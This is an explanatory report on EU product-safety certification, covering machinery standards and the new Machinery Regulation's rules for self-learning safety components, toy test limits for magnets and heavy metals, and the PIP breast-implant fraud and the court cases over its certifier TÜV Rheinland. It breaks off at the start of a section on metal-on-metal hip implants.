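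In March 2014 the European Commission gave notice of a formal objection to the visibility provisions of the standard EN 474-1. It concluded that the standard failed two of the Directive's requirements, on the driver's view of danger zones when starting the machine and on the view while operating it. In January 2015 it published a warning that withdrew the presumption of conformity for both. Until then, a manufacturer could follow the standard, build an excavator with dangerous blind spots, and still be legally presumed to have met both requirements.

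CECE, the association of European construction equipment manufacturers, objected that losing the presumption did not make the machines dangerous or non-compliant, and that no market surveillance authority had taken action against an earth-moving machine over visibility (CECE, 2016). The legal argument is correct, but the lack of enforcement proves less, because authorities inspect few machines and find it harder to act against one that follows a cited standard.

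The consequences for manufacturers were mild. Excavators aren't on the Annex IV list, so their makers could still self-certify and only had to provide more detailed evidence that drivers could see enough. Repairing the standard has been slow. In 2022 the Official Journal still carried a restriction because of inadequate visibility from hydraulic excavators. In October 2025 CECE (2025) complained that the Commission's assessment process was holding up another amendment, meant to resolve safety problems in the EN 474 series. Checks that are strict enough to reject a bad standard can also delay its replacement.

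Other machine standards have run into similar trouble to EN 474-1. At the April 2026 meeting, France objected to a 2013 standard for ride-on lawnmowers because the mowers can roll over, and cited accident data. Other member states also pointed to safety gaps, but the Commission postponed the matter to the next meeting. The Commission had also recently restricted a standard for garden shredders.

### What changes in January 2027

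*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) would have ended self-certification for all high-risk machines. Some market surveillance authorities and notified bodies had argued that outside certification makes machines safer and leaves less for inspectors to do later. Manufacturers wanted to keep the option to self-certify because notified bodies are expensive. The Parliament and the Council compromised by splitting the list of high-risk machines in two.

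Part A of the new list has six categories that require outside assessment whatever standards the manufacturer follows. Four are mechanical: vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated tools such as nail guns, the removable shafts that transmit power from a tractor to another machine, and the guards for those shafts. The other two involve machine learning and cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202*, 2023) and machinery with such systems built in to perform a safety function. Part B, which includes circular saws and chain saws, keeps the old exemption.

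| | Directive 2006/42/EC | Regulation 2023/1230 |
|---|---|---|
| Excavator | Manufacturer alone | Manufacturer alone |
| Circular saw, standards cover everything and the maker follows them | Manufacturer alone, if it wishes | Manufacturer alone, if it wishes |
| Circular saw, standards leave a gap or the maker departs from them | Notified body | Notified body |
| Vehicle lift, standards cover everything and the maker follows them | Manufacturer alone, if it wishes | Notified body |
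| Safety component with self-evolving machine learning | No special rule | Notified body |

The Regulation gives four grounds for putting a category with a serious inherent risk into Part A:

- no harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements;
- similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the manufacturer has taken its precautions;
- manufacturers repeatedly apply the standards wrongly, and market surveillance has not led to major improvements;
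- the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain.

With the third ground, legislators conceded that a manufacturer's claim to have followed a standard can be wrong, and that inspectors may not correct the problem. But it's odd that vehicle lifts are in Part A, because they were one of the two products in the joint campaign, in which the type-examined products had more faults. Legislators may have had good reasons, such as how badly a falling car can injure a mechanic, but the campaign gives little reason to expect that a notified body will make the lifts safer.

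The case for outside assessment is stronger for machine learning. A press designer can measure how quickly the press stops and calculate where the light curtain has to go. A safety system that keeps learning after it is sold may come to behave in ways its designer never tested. In its proposal, the Commission doubted that manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. But the outside examiner, called a notified body, doesn't have a better method. It may not test the component at all, because the manufacturer can choose full quality assurance, in which the notified body mainly audits the firm.

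It's also unclear which systems the new category covers. A system that keeps adjusting itself on the factory floor clearly belongs in it. A camera system that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes may not, though "partially self-evolving" could be read to include it. The Commission's expert group is drafting non-binding guidance on AI.

Some Part B manufacturers may lose the self-certification route as well, at least for a while. They can use it only if standards cover all the relevant requirements, and the Regulation adds requirements on cybersecurity and AI that many older standards don't address. In April 2026 the Commission and the standards bodies were close to finishing a review of about 670 standards, and the Commission expected to cite some of them with restrictions. If a circular saw has digital parts that no cited standard covers, its manufacturer will need a notified body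 even if the saw meets every mechanical standard.

A draft amendment, CEN's *EN 474-1:2022/prA1*, would exclude autonomous mobile machinery from the main standard for excavators. Excavators are on neither part of the new list, so a manufacturer may still certify a driverless one itself, unless the machine contains a self-evolving safety system. Under the amendment, the manufacturer would have to do so without help from that standard.

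## What did exact test limits achieve for toys?

Toys have some of the most exact tests in EU product law, set out in the EN 71 series of harmonised standards. Toys that meet these standards get a presumption of conformity. EN 71-1 covers mechanical and physical hazards such as choking, and EN 71-3 covers metals that leach out of paint and other materials. For many toy hazards, EN 71 sets a numerical limit, whereas a press designer following EN ISO 12100 has to decide when a risk is low enough.

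These limits seem to work well when the drafters knew about the hazard and the manufacturer applies the standard. They did not cover strong magnets until after children had been injured, and they offer little protection against toys from sellers who ignore them.

### The cylinder and the magnet limit

The small-parts cylinder is a short tube, a little over 3 cm wide, with a sloping floor. A laboratory twists, pulls, drops and strikes a toy, then puts any piece that comes off into the cylinder. If the piece fits entirely inside, a small child could choke on or swallow it, so a toy for children under three fails.

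Magnets need a second measurement. Under EN 71-1, a magnet that can come off a toy must either be too big for the cylinder or have a magnetic flux index below 50 kG²mm². ISO (2012) uses the same limit in its own toy standard. The formula is:

flux index = B² × A

B is the highest flux density at the magnet's surface, in kilogauss, and A is the area of its pole, in square millimetres. The Government of Canada's *Toys Regulations* (2011) describe how to measure the index. A technician moves the probe of a gauss meter slowly across the whole surface and records the highest reading, then breaks the toy open if necessary to get the magnet out and measure it.

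Suppose a magnet has a flux density of 3.5 kG and a pole area of 5 mm². Its index is 3.5² × 5, or about 61. The magnet is only a few millimetres across, so it fits in the cylinder and the toy fails. The manufacturer could switch to a 3.1 kG magnet of the same size, which would have an index of 48, or fix the original magnet inside a piece of wood or plastic that is too big for the cylinder and survives the pull and drop tests.

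The result is also repeatable. The Canadian rules require a gauss meter accurate to 1.5 percent and a caliper accurate to 0.1 mm. Even if both instruments were off by that much, a round magnet like this one would score between 55 and 68, so any competent laboratory should fail it. Agreement between laboratories is much harder to get with red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave.

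The formula has a physical basis, because a magnet's pull on a flat piece of iron grows with the same product, B² × A. In an idealised calculation, the threshold corresponds to a pull of about 0.2 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 grams. But the index describes a single magnet, and the serious injuries happen when a child swallows two or more.

### How the magnet limit came about

In 2006 and 2007, a toy could pass every test in EN 71-1 and still contain magnets strong enough to kill a child. The standard had no technical requirements for magnets, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 April 2008* (2008). EU rules on small parts protected young children but did not deal properly with magnets in toys for children over three. If a child swallows more than one magnet, the magnets can attract each other inside the body and perforate or block the intestine.

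Toy makers had long used magnets, but the magnets had become more powerful and came loose more easily when attached in the old way. The reported injuries were to children aged 10 months to 12 years. Several needed major surgery, and one child in the United States died. In the summer of 2007, manufacturers recalled more than 18 million magnetic toys worldwide.

Member states had told the Commission about accidents with magnetic toys in the United States in 2006, and in 2007 they reported incidents with toys on the European market. On 25 May 2007 the Commission issued its *Standardisation Mandate to CEN to Draw Up a Standard for Magnetic Toys* (2007), which gave CEN 24 months from accepting the request to produce the standard.

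While CEN worked on the standard, the Commission used its powers under general product safety law to require a warning on magnetic toys from 21 July 2008. The Commission called this a "partial, temporary, short-term solution". The warning told parents about the danger but did not stop the magnets from falling out. The decision expired on 21 April 2009, according to EU Monitor's *Decision 2008/329*.

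CEN's deadline therefore fell in mid-2009 at the earliest, about three years after the first reports of injuries. In 2007, American standard-setters had revised their toy standard to address magnets. This suggests that Europe could have had a test sooner, and that procedure rather than engineering caused much of the delay.

Toys already needed a type examination where the standards left a gap, so manufacturers should have sent magnetic toys to an outside examiner even before the injuries. But a manufacturer would do this only if it had recognised the hazard, and the examiner would have had no European magnet limit to test against. It is unclear how many of the recalled toys had been type-examined.

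### What should a heavy-metal limit measure?

Experts can disagree about whether a laboratory is measuring the right thing, even when its measurements are precise. Germany and the European Commission had such a dispute over metals in toys from 2011 to 2015.

The EU's 1988 toy directive limited the bioavailability of metals, roughly the amount of each that a toy could make available to a child's body each day. For mercury, the limit was 0.5 micrograms. Based on the assumption that a child swallows 8 milligrams of toy material a day, the standard EN 71-3 converted this into a concentration that a laboratory could check, 60 milligrams per kilogram of material.

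The 2009 directive instead limited migration, the amount of metal that comes out of each kilogram of material, and set separate limits for three kinds of material. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012) explains the calculation. Legislators took the daily intake that scientists considered tolerable per kilogram of body weight and allotted 5 or 10 percent of it to toys. They multiplied this share by a child's weight, taken as 7.5 kg, and divided by the amount of material the child might swallow in a day. For mercury, all three limits correspond to an intake of about 0.75 micrograms a day.

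| Toy material | Amount a child is assumed to swallow per day | EU mercury limit from 2009 directive | Old mercury limit, as converted by EN 71-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped off, such as a paint coating | 8 mg | 94 mg/kg | 60 mg/kg |
| Dry, brittle, powder-like or pliable, such as chalk | 100 mg | 7.5 mg/kg | 60 mg/kg |
| Liquid or sticky, such as slime | 400 mg | 1.9 mg/kg | 60 mg/kg |

Germany had voted against the directive and asked to keep the old limits for five metals. It pointed out that the mercury limit for scraped-off material had risen from 60 to 94. But the new mercury limits were eight times stricter for dry material and about thirty times stricter for liquids.

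In 2014 the EU's General Court ruled against Germany on mercury, arsenic and antimony in *Germany v Commission* (case T-198/12). According to Courthouse News, the court noted that children can get at dry or liquid material more easily than a coating they have to scrape off. Germany appealed and lost (case C-360/14 P). A country may judge a health risk differently from EU legislators even without new science, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015). But it has to show that its own rules protect people better, which Germany had not done. Germany had also conceded that it expected no harm from the new mercury limits.

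As a daily dose, Germany's limit of 0.5 micrograms seems stricter than the EU's 0.75. The ruling looks right on the figures in the table, but Germany's limit looks lax only after EN 71-3 converts it into a concentration, assuming that a child swallows just 8 milligrams of any material. The institutions also disagreed about what migration meant. The European Commission defined it as what comes out of the toy and is absorbed by the body. The General Court of the European Union's *Tribunalul confirmă decizia Comisiei potrivit căreia Germania nu poate menține valorile sale* (2014) describes it as what the toy can release before the child absorbs it.

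Germany had a stronger case on lead. In 2010, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that there was no scientific basis for a safe threshold for lead. By March 2012, the Commission accepted that the directive's lead limits, which would not apply until July 2013, no longer protected children adequately. The Commission let Germany keep its old lead limit until 21 July 2013, one day after the old EU limits expired. The General Court annulled that time limit because it turned the approval into a refusal in practice. By then the Commission had changed the barium limits, so the court didn't need to rule on them.

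The Commission also accepted Germany's argument about nitrosamines, a group of chemicals in rubber, some of which probably cause cancer. The EU had taken its limit for rubber toys, 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, from a scientific opinion on balloons, which assumed that children were exposed for 5 hours a year. Germany countered that children under three put things in their mouths for about 3 hours a day, more than 200 times as long. The limit was as exact as any other toy limit, but it rested on a poor assumption about how children would use the product.

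### How many toys fail?

In 2022, 13 authorities from 12 European countries collected 145 toys with magnets and had one laboratory test them against EN 71-1. The European Commission's *Toys with magnets* reports that 20 of the toys, or 14 percent, failed at least one test. The authorities chose the toys with their own markets in mind rather than at random, so the 14 percent isn't an estimate for all magnetic toys on sale.

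Twelve of the 15 novelty toys, such as sets of small magnetic balls, failed the magnet requirements, compared with 2 of the other 130 toys. This is fairly good evidence that makers of ordinary toys can meet an exact limit and usually do. It doesn't prove that the limit caused them to use safer magnets, since the recalls had already pushed many producers to redesign their toys.

Of the toys bought online, 24 percent failed, compared with 8 percent of those bought in physical shops. The kinds of toys sold online may explain part of this difference, because the authorities found small, strong magnets on online marketplaces and at street markets.

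The failure rate also depends heavily on what inspectors count as a failure. They found faults in the warnings, markings or instructions of 77 toys, 60 of which had passed every laboratory test. If these faults count, 55 percent of the sample failed. But the authorities judged only 12 toys, about 8 percent, to pose a serious risk. A missing age warning can matter a great deal, such as on a toy with small balls, but reporting 55 percent would mislead readers about how many toys had dangerous magnets.

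Most magnetic ball sets reach children because sellers don't apply the standard. They mostly sell these sets without a CE mark and often label them for people over 14. The authorities agreed in 2012 that such sets are toys even when the seller intends them for adults. The Commission repeated this in December 2023, according to SGS's *EU Commission Publishes Note Regarding Magnetic Gadgets* (2024). A stricter magnet limit wouldn't stop sellers who claim the product isn't a toy.

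But the laboratory also found flaws in the standard. EN 71-1 requires a laboratory to test only one ball from a set, yet different balls from the same set gave considerably different readings. In some sets the magnetism came from a coating, so the reading varied with the colour and thickness of the paint. A laboratory could therefore pass a dangerous set if it happened to test a weak ball. The standard also did not account for the combined strength of several balls, even though children play with the whole set. The European Commission recommended that CEN review the method.

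Authorities sent a record 4,671 alerts through the EU's Safety Gate system in 2025, 13 percent more than in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026). Toys accounted for 16 percent of alerts according to EUbusiness' *Cosmetics the most dangerous products on EU market* (2026), which is roughly 750.

These are counts of alerts, not failure rates, and more alerts may mean more dangerous products, more inspections, or both. Bromley Council's *Peanfun Magnetic Putty* describes a typical alert, about a tin of putty with a small, loose magnet that was stronger than EN 71-1 allows. The existing test could identify the danger, but the seller put the putty on the market anyway.

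### What the new toy law changes

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) replaces the 2009 directive on 1 August 2030. Type-examination certificates issued under the directive can remain valid until 1 February 2031, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

The Regulation keeps self-certification for toys that cited standards or common specifications fully cover. A manufacturer needs a type examination if:

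- no such standards or specifications exist for some of those requirements;
- it hasn't applied them, or has applied them only in part;
- the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction that affects the toy;
- it thinks that the toy's nature, design, construction or purpose calls for an outside examination.

The manufacturer identifies the relevant requirements in its own safety assessment. If it overlooks a new hazard, as many did with magnets, it may wrongly conclude that the standards cover everything and skip the outside examination. The Regulation keeps this weakness but adds specific legal requirements for strong magnets and for materials that expand when swallowed.

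The Regulation also makes it easier to act when a standard has missed something. The European Union acknowledges in it that some toys met all the specific safety requirements and still put children at risk. National authorities can act against such toys. If they disagree about what to do and the other procedures can't deal with the risk, the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall across the EU. In a case like the magnets, the Commission would no longer have to use powers from general product safety law. But someone still has to notice the danger first, probably because a child has been hurt.

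The Regulation also tightens the chemical rules, generally banning several groups of harmful substances, including those that cause cancer or disrupt hormones. For lead, mercury, arsenic and some other metals, it calls for limits at half the level that the relevant scientific body considers safe. The Commission must also ask the European Chemicals Agency for new opinions on nitrosamines and on four metals, including lead and mercury, so some of the limits from the German dispute may change again.

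Each toy will need a digital product passport, an online record in which the manufacturer states that the toy complies. Before releasing an imported toy, customs will automatically check that its registration and product codes match those in an EU registry. This should catch sellers who haven't done the paperwork, but it won't catch a seller who registers a dangerous toy and states that it is safe, because the check doesn't involve testing the toy.

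Online marketplaces will have to design their sites so that sellers can show the CE mark, the warnings and a link to the passport. The Commission may go further with a draft law that would make marketplaces liable, charge a fee for market surveillance and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026). Many of the failures in 2022 involved products whose sellers avoided the toy rules altogether, so better enforcement would probably prevent more injuries than stricter limits.

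The European Union expects manufacturers of internet-connected toys to consider risks to children's mental health where appropriate. Laboratories can check whether a part fits in a cylinder, but it is hard to see an equivalent test for whether a talking doll makes a child anxious. The Regulation leaves hazards from AI in toys to the AI Act.

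## How did PIP breast implants keep their CE mark for years?

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. From 2002 to 2010 it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Most toys and machines can be sold without an outside examination, but breast implants require one. PIP's examiner was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, which audited PIP about once a year and kept renewing its approval but never discovered the fraud.

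French and German courts have spent more than a decade on whether the body that certified PIP should have detected the fraud. The French judgments also give the best account of how the fraud worked, because they draw on the work of criminal investigators who compared PIP's purchases with its production and questioned the auditors.

### What TÜV examined

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991, according to DGS/Afssaps' *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, the French health authorities' own account of the case. TÜV first approved the company's quality system in October 1997. It renewed the approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court.

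The EU's medical device law at the time was Directive 93/42/EEC. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* divides a notified body's work under the directive into three tasks. As PIP's notified body, TÜV had to inspect the company's quality system, examine the implants' design file, and carry out surveillance to check that PIP kept to the approved system.

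TÜV could do all of this without opening an implant, relying largely on documents that PIP's own staff had written.

PIP did not have to submit a design file until the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class. It submitted the file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a certificate on 15 March, less than three weeks later. The file listed the filling as a medical gel made by the American supplier NuSil. But the criminal investigation found that PIP had been using another gel since October 2002, the same month in which TÜV renewed its approval of the quality system. By the time TÜV certified the design, much of PIP's production no longer followed it.

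Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date the switch earlier, to around 2000. The later date is probably more reliable because it comes from the criminal investigation.

### How PIP hid the gel

To save money, PIP filled some implants with industrial gel instead of the approved gel, apparently at random. A woman with PIP implants therefore couldn't find out which gel she had unless a surgeon removed them.

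PIP's staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the purchasing database and hid the gel when they knew auditors were coming. TÜV made this easy by announcing its visits. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced. In court, TÜV counted thirteen audits, on average 11.5 months apart, though it carried out none in 2005. The two counts presumably cover different periods or kinds of audit.

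PIP left one trace in its records of NuSil gel. According to the Cour de cassation, the company did not falsify these records, and they showed that purchases fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants of the type for which NuSil gel was the only approved filling. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during their visit from 24 to 26 November that year.

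Sources disagree on whether PIP falsified invoices. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it did, to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. If so, comparing purchases with production would have revealed nothing. The French courts found no such falsification, and their version deserves more weight because they had the results of the criminal investigation.

The auditors, who came mostly from TÜV's French subsidiary, repeatedly found problems at PIP. The sterilisation process and the system for recording harm to patients were inadequate, and the auditors could not check the complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006. But they played down these faults and recommended keeping the certificate, as the Paris Court of Appeal found and the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) accepted.

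The same judgment describes a relationship that had grown steadily closer since 1997. The subsidiary handled PIP's business dealings with the notified body, including setting the certification fee. TÜV objected that most of the examples of closeness dated from after 2006 and that none proved a lack of independence. Even so, people from the subsidiary that set the fee were also judging whether PIP should keep its certification.

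### Warning signs elsewhere

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP in 2000 and sent it a warning letter. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, a commercial court in Toulon held that the FDA had discovered industrial silicone. That finding is hard to reconcile with a fraud that began in October 2002. But TÜV told the Cour de cassation that the letter concerned saline implants, and that nobody had shown it the letter at the time.

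Even if TÜV's account is correct, the letter was a reason to watch the factory more closely. The French regulator, then called AFSSAPS and now ANSM, missed it too. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, the health authorities' 2012 report criticised the agency for not taking account of the FDA's refusal to approve PIP implants.

Other authorities saw other fragments:

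- In December 2000 AFSSAPS suspended PIP's silicone implants because the company hadn't supplied documents, and lifted the suspension in April 2001 once it had.
- In 2003 the Australian regulator noted faults in the factory, including holes in the floor.
- British authorities told their German counterparts about ruptured implants.
- In 2007 a German authority asked TÜV why incident reports were taking so long to process.

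None of these pointed directly to the gel. A body that had seen all of them might have become suspicious, but regulators had no duty to send incident reports to the notified body. TÜV, which audited the factory about once a year, therefore lacked much of the outside information about it.

The rupture figures didn't look alarming at first. Citing the French authorities' report, TÜV argued that the cumulative rupture rate for PIP's silicone implants from 2002 to 2007 was about 0.04 percent, in line with other manufacturers, and that the regulator saw an increase only at the end of 2009. These figures are weak evidence that the implants were sound. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said the regulator followed replacement rates that the manufacturers themselves recorded, and TÜV's own auditors had found PIP's handling of complaints inadequate.

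The regulator may also have been slow. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the news site Mediapart reported that an unpublished internal review had concluded that the regulator should have reacted in 2007, or in 2008 at the latest. The regulator denied concealing information.

### The inspection of March 2010

A surgeon eventually reported problems to AFSSAPS, and other incident reports were increasing. The agency asked PIP to explain and got no satisfactory answer, according to ANSM's *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013). It then inspected the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010 and found that PIP had made many implants with a gel other than the one in its file. On 29 March the agency suspended sales. PIP went into liquidation the next day, and TÜV suspended the company's certificates.

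So it was injuries that led to the discovery, more than seven years after the fraud began.

About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants when sales stopped, according to ANSM. The worldwide total is less certain. Olivier Aumaître, a lawyer for the victims, put it at 400,000 in Le Quotidien du Médecin, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write of hundreds of thousands. Some of these women had implants that did not contain industrial gel.

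The French authorities considered the gel an irritant and the implants likely to rupture early, and the health ministry later asked surgeons to offer removal even to women without symptoms. By the end of September 2012, surgeons had removed implants from 9,361 women as a precaution. ANSM reported that in 79 percent of these cases the surgeon found the implants intact and the woman had no clinical signs. The fraud still harmed thousands of these women, because they had an operation they would probably not have needed if they could have trusted the certificate.

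### Which checks would have exposed the fraud?

Four fairly simple checks could have revealed the switch, but TÜV had no general duty to do any of them. The directive required it to carry out appropriate inspections periodically, and allowed it to visit without warning and run tests during those visits.

| Check | What the auditors would probably have found | Generally required? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare gel purchases with the number of implants made | No approved gel bought in 2004, about 20,000 implants made | No |
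| Ask NuSil how much gel it had delivered | The same gap, from a source PIP didn't control | No |
| Visit without warning | Drums of industrial gel, and orders for it | No, but allowed |
| Test implants taken from PIP's stock | A gel that didn't match the design file | No, but allowed |

The last check depends on who picks the implants. Suppose half of those in PIP's storeroom contained industrial gel. An auditor who took five at random would have had about a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵) of getting only ones with approved gel. If PIP had picked the five, the auditor would have learned nothing, because PIP also made implants with the approved gel and could have supplied only those.

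The appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found that an unannounced inspection would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the gel only when they knew of an audit in advance. The health authorities' 2012 report concluded that even a surprise inspection might have failed against such an elaborate deception, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The courts' argument is stronger because it rests on a specific finding about how PIP behaved. The authorities also had a reason to stress how clever the fraud was, because they had missed it themselves.

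Still, the courts' reasoning applies to a single unexpected visit. If TÜV had made surprise visits every year, PIP could have stored the industrial gel elsewhere and brought it in as needed. This would have cost money and involved more people, so the visits would have made the fraud harder, but perhaps not impossible. The purchase comparison is less vulnerable to evasion, because PIP would have had to forge records that an auditor could check with NuSil.

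### What Schmitt decided

PIP was bankrupt, so victims instead sued its insurer or their surgeons, clinics or regulators. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had looked properly at delivery notes and invoices.

A German district court dismissed her claim in 2013. It said she had not proved that she was injured or that her implants contained industrial gel, and that TÜV had broken no rule. The appeal court agreed that TÜV was not liable, mainly because it thought certification was meant to let manufacturers sell their products, not to protect patients. It also thought announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious.

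Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. In February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, including suspending or withdrawing a certificate where appropriate.

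The Court disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification, holding that a notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients. But the directive gave patients no right to compensation if the notified body failed to protect them, so whether they could sue depended on national law.

Lawyers found the ruling hard to apply. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Defective medical devices*, call it "somewhat circular", because the notified body still judges which steps are necessary. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen question how a notified body would find evidence of fraud, except from public sources, if it need not look at records, test products or make unannounced visits.

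Much therefore depended on whether a court would treat TÜV as having evidence only if it had noticed that evidence, or also if the evidence was in documents its auditors had in front of them. The second test is much stricter for the auditor.

### What the national courts did with it

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Ms Schmitt's claim in June 2017. On the facts German procedure allowed her to rely on, the court could not conclude that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she got her implants.

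In France, the judgments went back and forth:

| Date | Court | Had TÜV failed in its duties? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Yes |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal, same case | No |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, second case | Yes |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, first case | 2015 judgment annulled, retrial in Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles Court of Appeal, similar case | No |
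| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal, second case | Yes |
| May 2021 | Paris Court of Appeal, first case | Yes, from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation, several cases | Yes, with some questions sent to Lyon |

The Toulon court had awarded the women interim damages of about €3,000 each in 2013, but after the 2015 judgment they faced having to repay a total of €5.8 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

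In October 2018, the Cour de cassation ordered the retrial that Hielard and Taix (2018) describe. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that, in applying *Schmitt*, the court made the vague duty to take all necessary steps more definite. A notified body faced with signs of non-compliance has to check the devices, check the records of raw-material purchases, or visit without warning.

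In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It pointed to the "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought and the implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The court ruled the claims of 13,456 people admissible and those of 6,205 others inadmissible. It granted each successful claimant an interim award of €3,000, about €40 million in total.

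In the case it retried, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) took a narrower view. It found that by 1 September 2006 TÜV had enough evidence of problems to justify a surprise visit and a look at PIP's commercial documents. TÜV did neither, so the court held it liable for implants that stayed on the market from that date until 6 April 2010. Women who had received their implants earlier lost their claims. TÜV objected that the judges never explained why September 2006 was decisive. The criticism is fair, because faults had been accumulating for years and the strongest evidence, the missing gel, dated from 2004.

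On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, but ruled that both appeal courts had erred about when its responsibility began. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001, which was too early because the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. In one distributor's claim, the Paris court had chosen too late a date, September 2006, despite finding that the purchase records were already suspicious before then. The Cour de cassation sent these questions, along with the damages in the Aix case, to the Lyon Court of Appeal.

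It reasoned that TÜV could not defend itself by saying it had no evidence of a problem. The auditors had acknowledged that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit. They had checked the purchasing department, and the records they looked at showed that something was wrong.

This helps to explain why the German and French courts reached opposite results under the same EU ruling. They may have disagreed about how alert an auditor must be, but they also considered different facts. Ms Schmitt argued her case in Germany without the findings that later became central in France.

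The Cour de cassation also accepted claims from women and distributors outside the EU. TÜV had argued that the CE mark only lets products move around the European market, and that other countries make their own decisions. The judges replied that the mark suggests strict safety controls and that users elsewhere trust it. When AFSSAPS raised the alarm, authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued warnings or moved to stop sales, so an earlier alarm would probably have protected patients there.

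Two more rulings by the Cour de cassation, in January and June 2024, confirmed that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out unannounced or targeted inspections. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports both rulings, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) gives the same account. In France at least, the principle seems settled, though the amount of compensation is still undecided.

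### TÜV's defence and its critics

TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) points out that the French criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of the fraud, and that PIP gave its auditors extensive documents describing the use of the declared gel. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that the company's legal role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products.

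TÜV is right about the general duties, and *Schmitt* supports its position. The criminal judgments help TÜV less, because a victim of fraud can still have been careless in failing to spot it.

The company's best argument is that comparing purchases with production looks simple only in hindsight. It told the Cour de cassation that the comparison would have been complicated. PIP bought seven other NuSil gels and many other materials, made several kinds of implant, and kept stocks. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel, calculate how much of it the relevant implants needed, and allow for stock and cancelled orders, without any reason to suspect that gel in particular. Auditors normally work by sampling, and they can't reconcile every material at every visit.

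This is unpersuasive because the missing material was the gel, which makes up most of a silicone implant. PIP had bought none of it in a year when it made about 20,000 implants. An auditor who checked only one material would have had good reason to choose the gel. Existing stock might have explained the lack of purchases, and asking PIP or NuSil could have settled that.

The critics put more of the blame on the system. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen argue that certification isn't designed to catch fraud and works largely because most firms are willing to follow the rules. They also think *Schmitt* shows that the directive puts free movement of goods ahead of patient safety. The medical journal Prescrire concludes from the case that courts are essential for holding manufacturers and notified bodies to account.

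If TÜV's account of its duties is correct, a notified body could do everything the directive generally required and still certify implants that contained the wrong material. TÜV offers this as a defence, and the critics make the same point as their main complaint. The French courts found that TÜV had failed to meet even the directive's undemanding standard, which is compatible with both the defence and the complaint.

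The rule in *Schmitt* also gives notified bodies an incentive to look at less, because their stricter duties begin only when they have evidence of a problem. The French courts weakened this incentive by holding TÜV responsible for what was in the records its auditors had checked. But a notified body could still limit its liability by checking fewer records, unless the law specifies which ones it must examine. The EU later made some of these checks compulsory.

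## Was PIP an exception?

PIP's certifier missed a deliberate fraud of a kind few manufacturers commit, but fraud is only one way for a dangerous product to get a CE certificate. Other certified implants have failed without similar fraud, and undercover reporters have found certifiers willing to encourage the makers of plainly dangerous implants.

### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip implant, a metal ball moves in a metal socket. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced one called the ASR in July 2003. It came in two versions, a total hip replacement and a resurfacing implant that capped the top of the thigh bone. About 93,000 patients worldwide had received an ASR by its recall in August 2010, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

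The two surfaces shed tiny metal particles as they rubbed together. *Framing the failure of medical implants* links the cobalt and chromium from such particles to inflammation around the joint, and adds that a hip could be failing even if the patient felt no pain.

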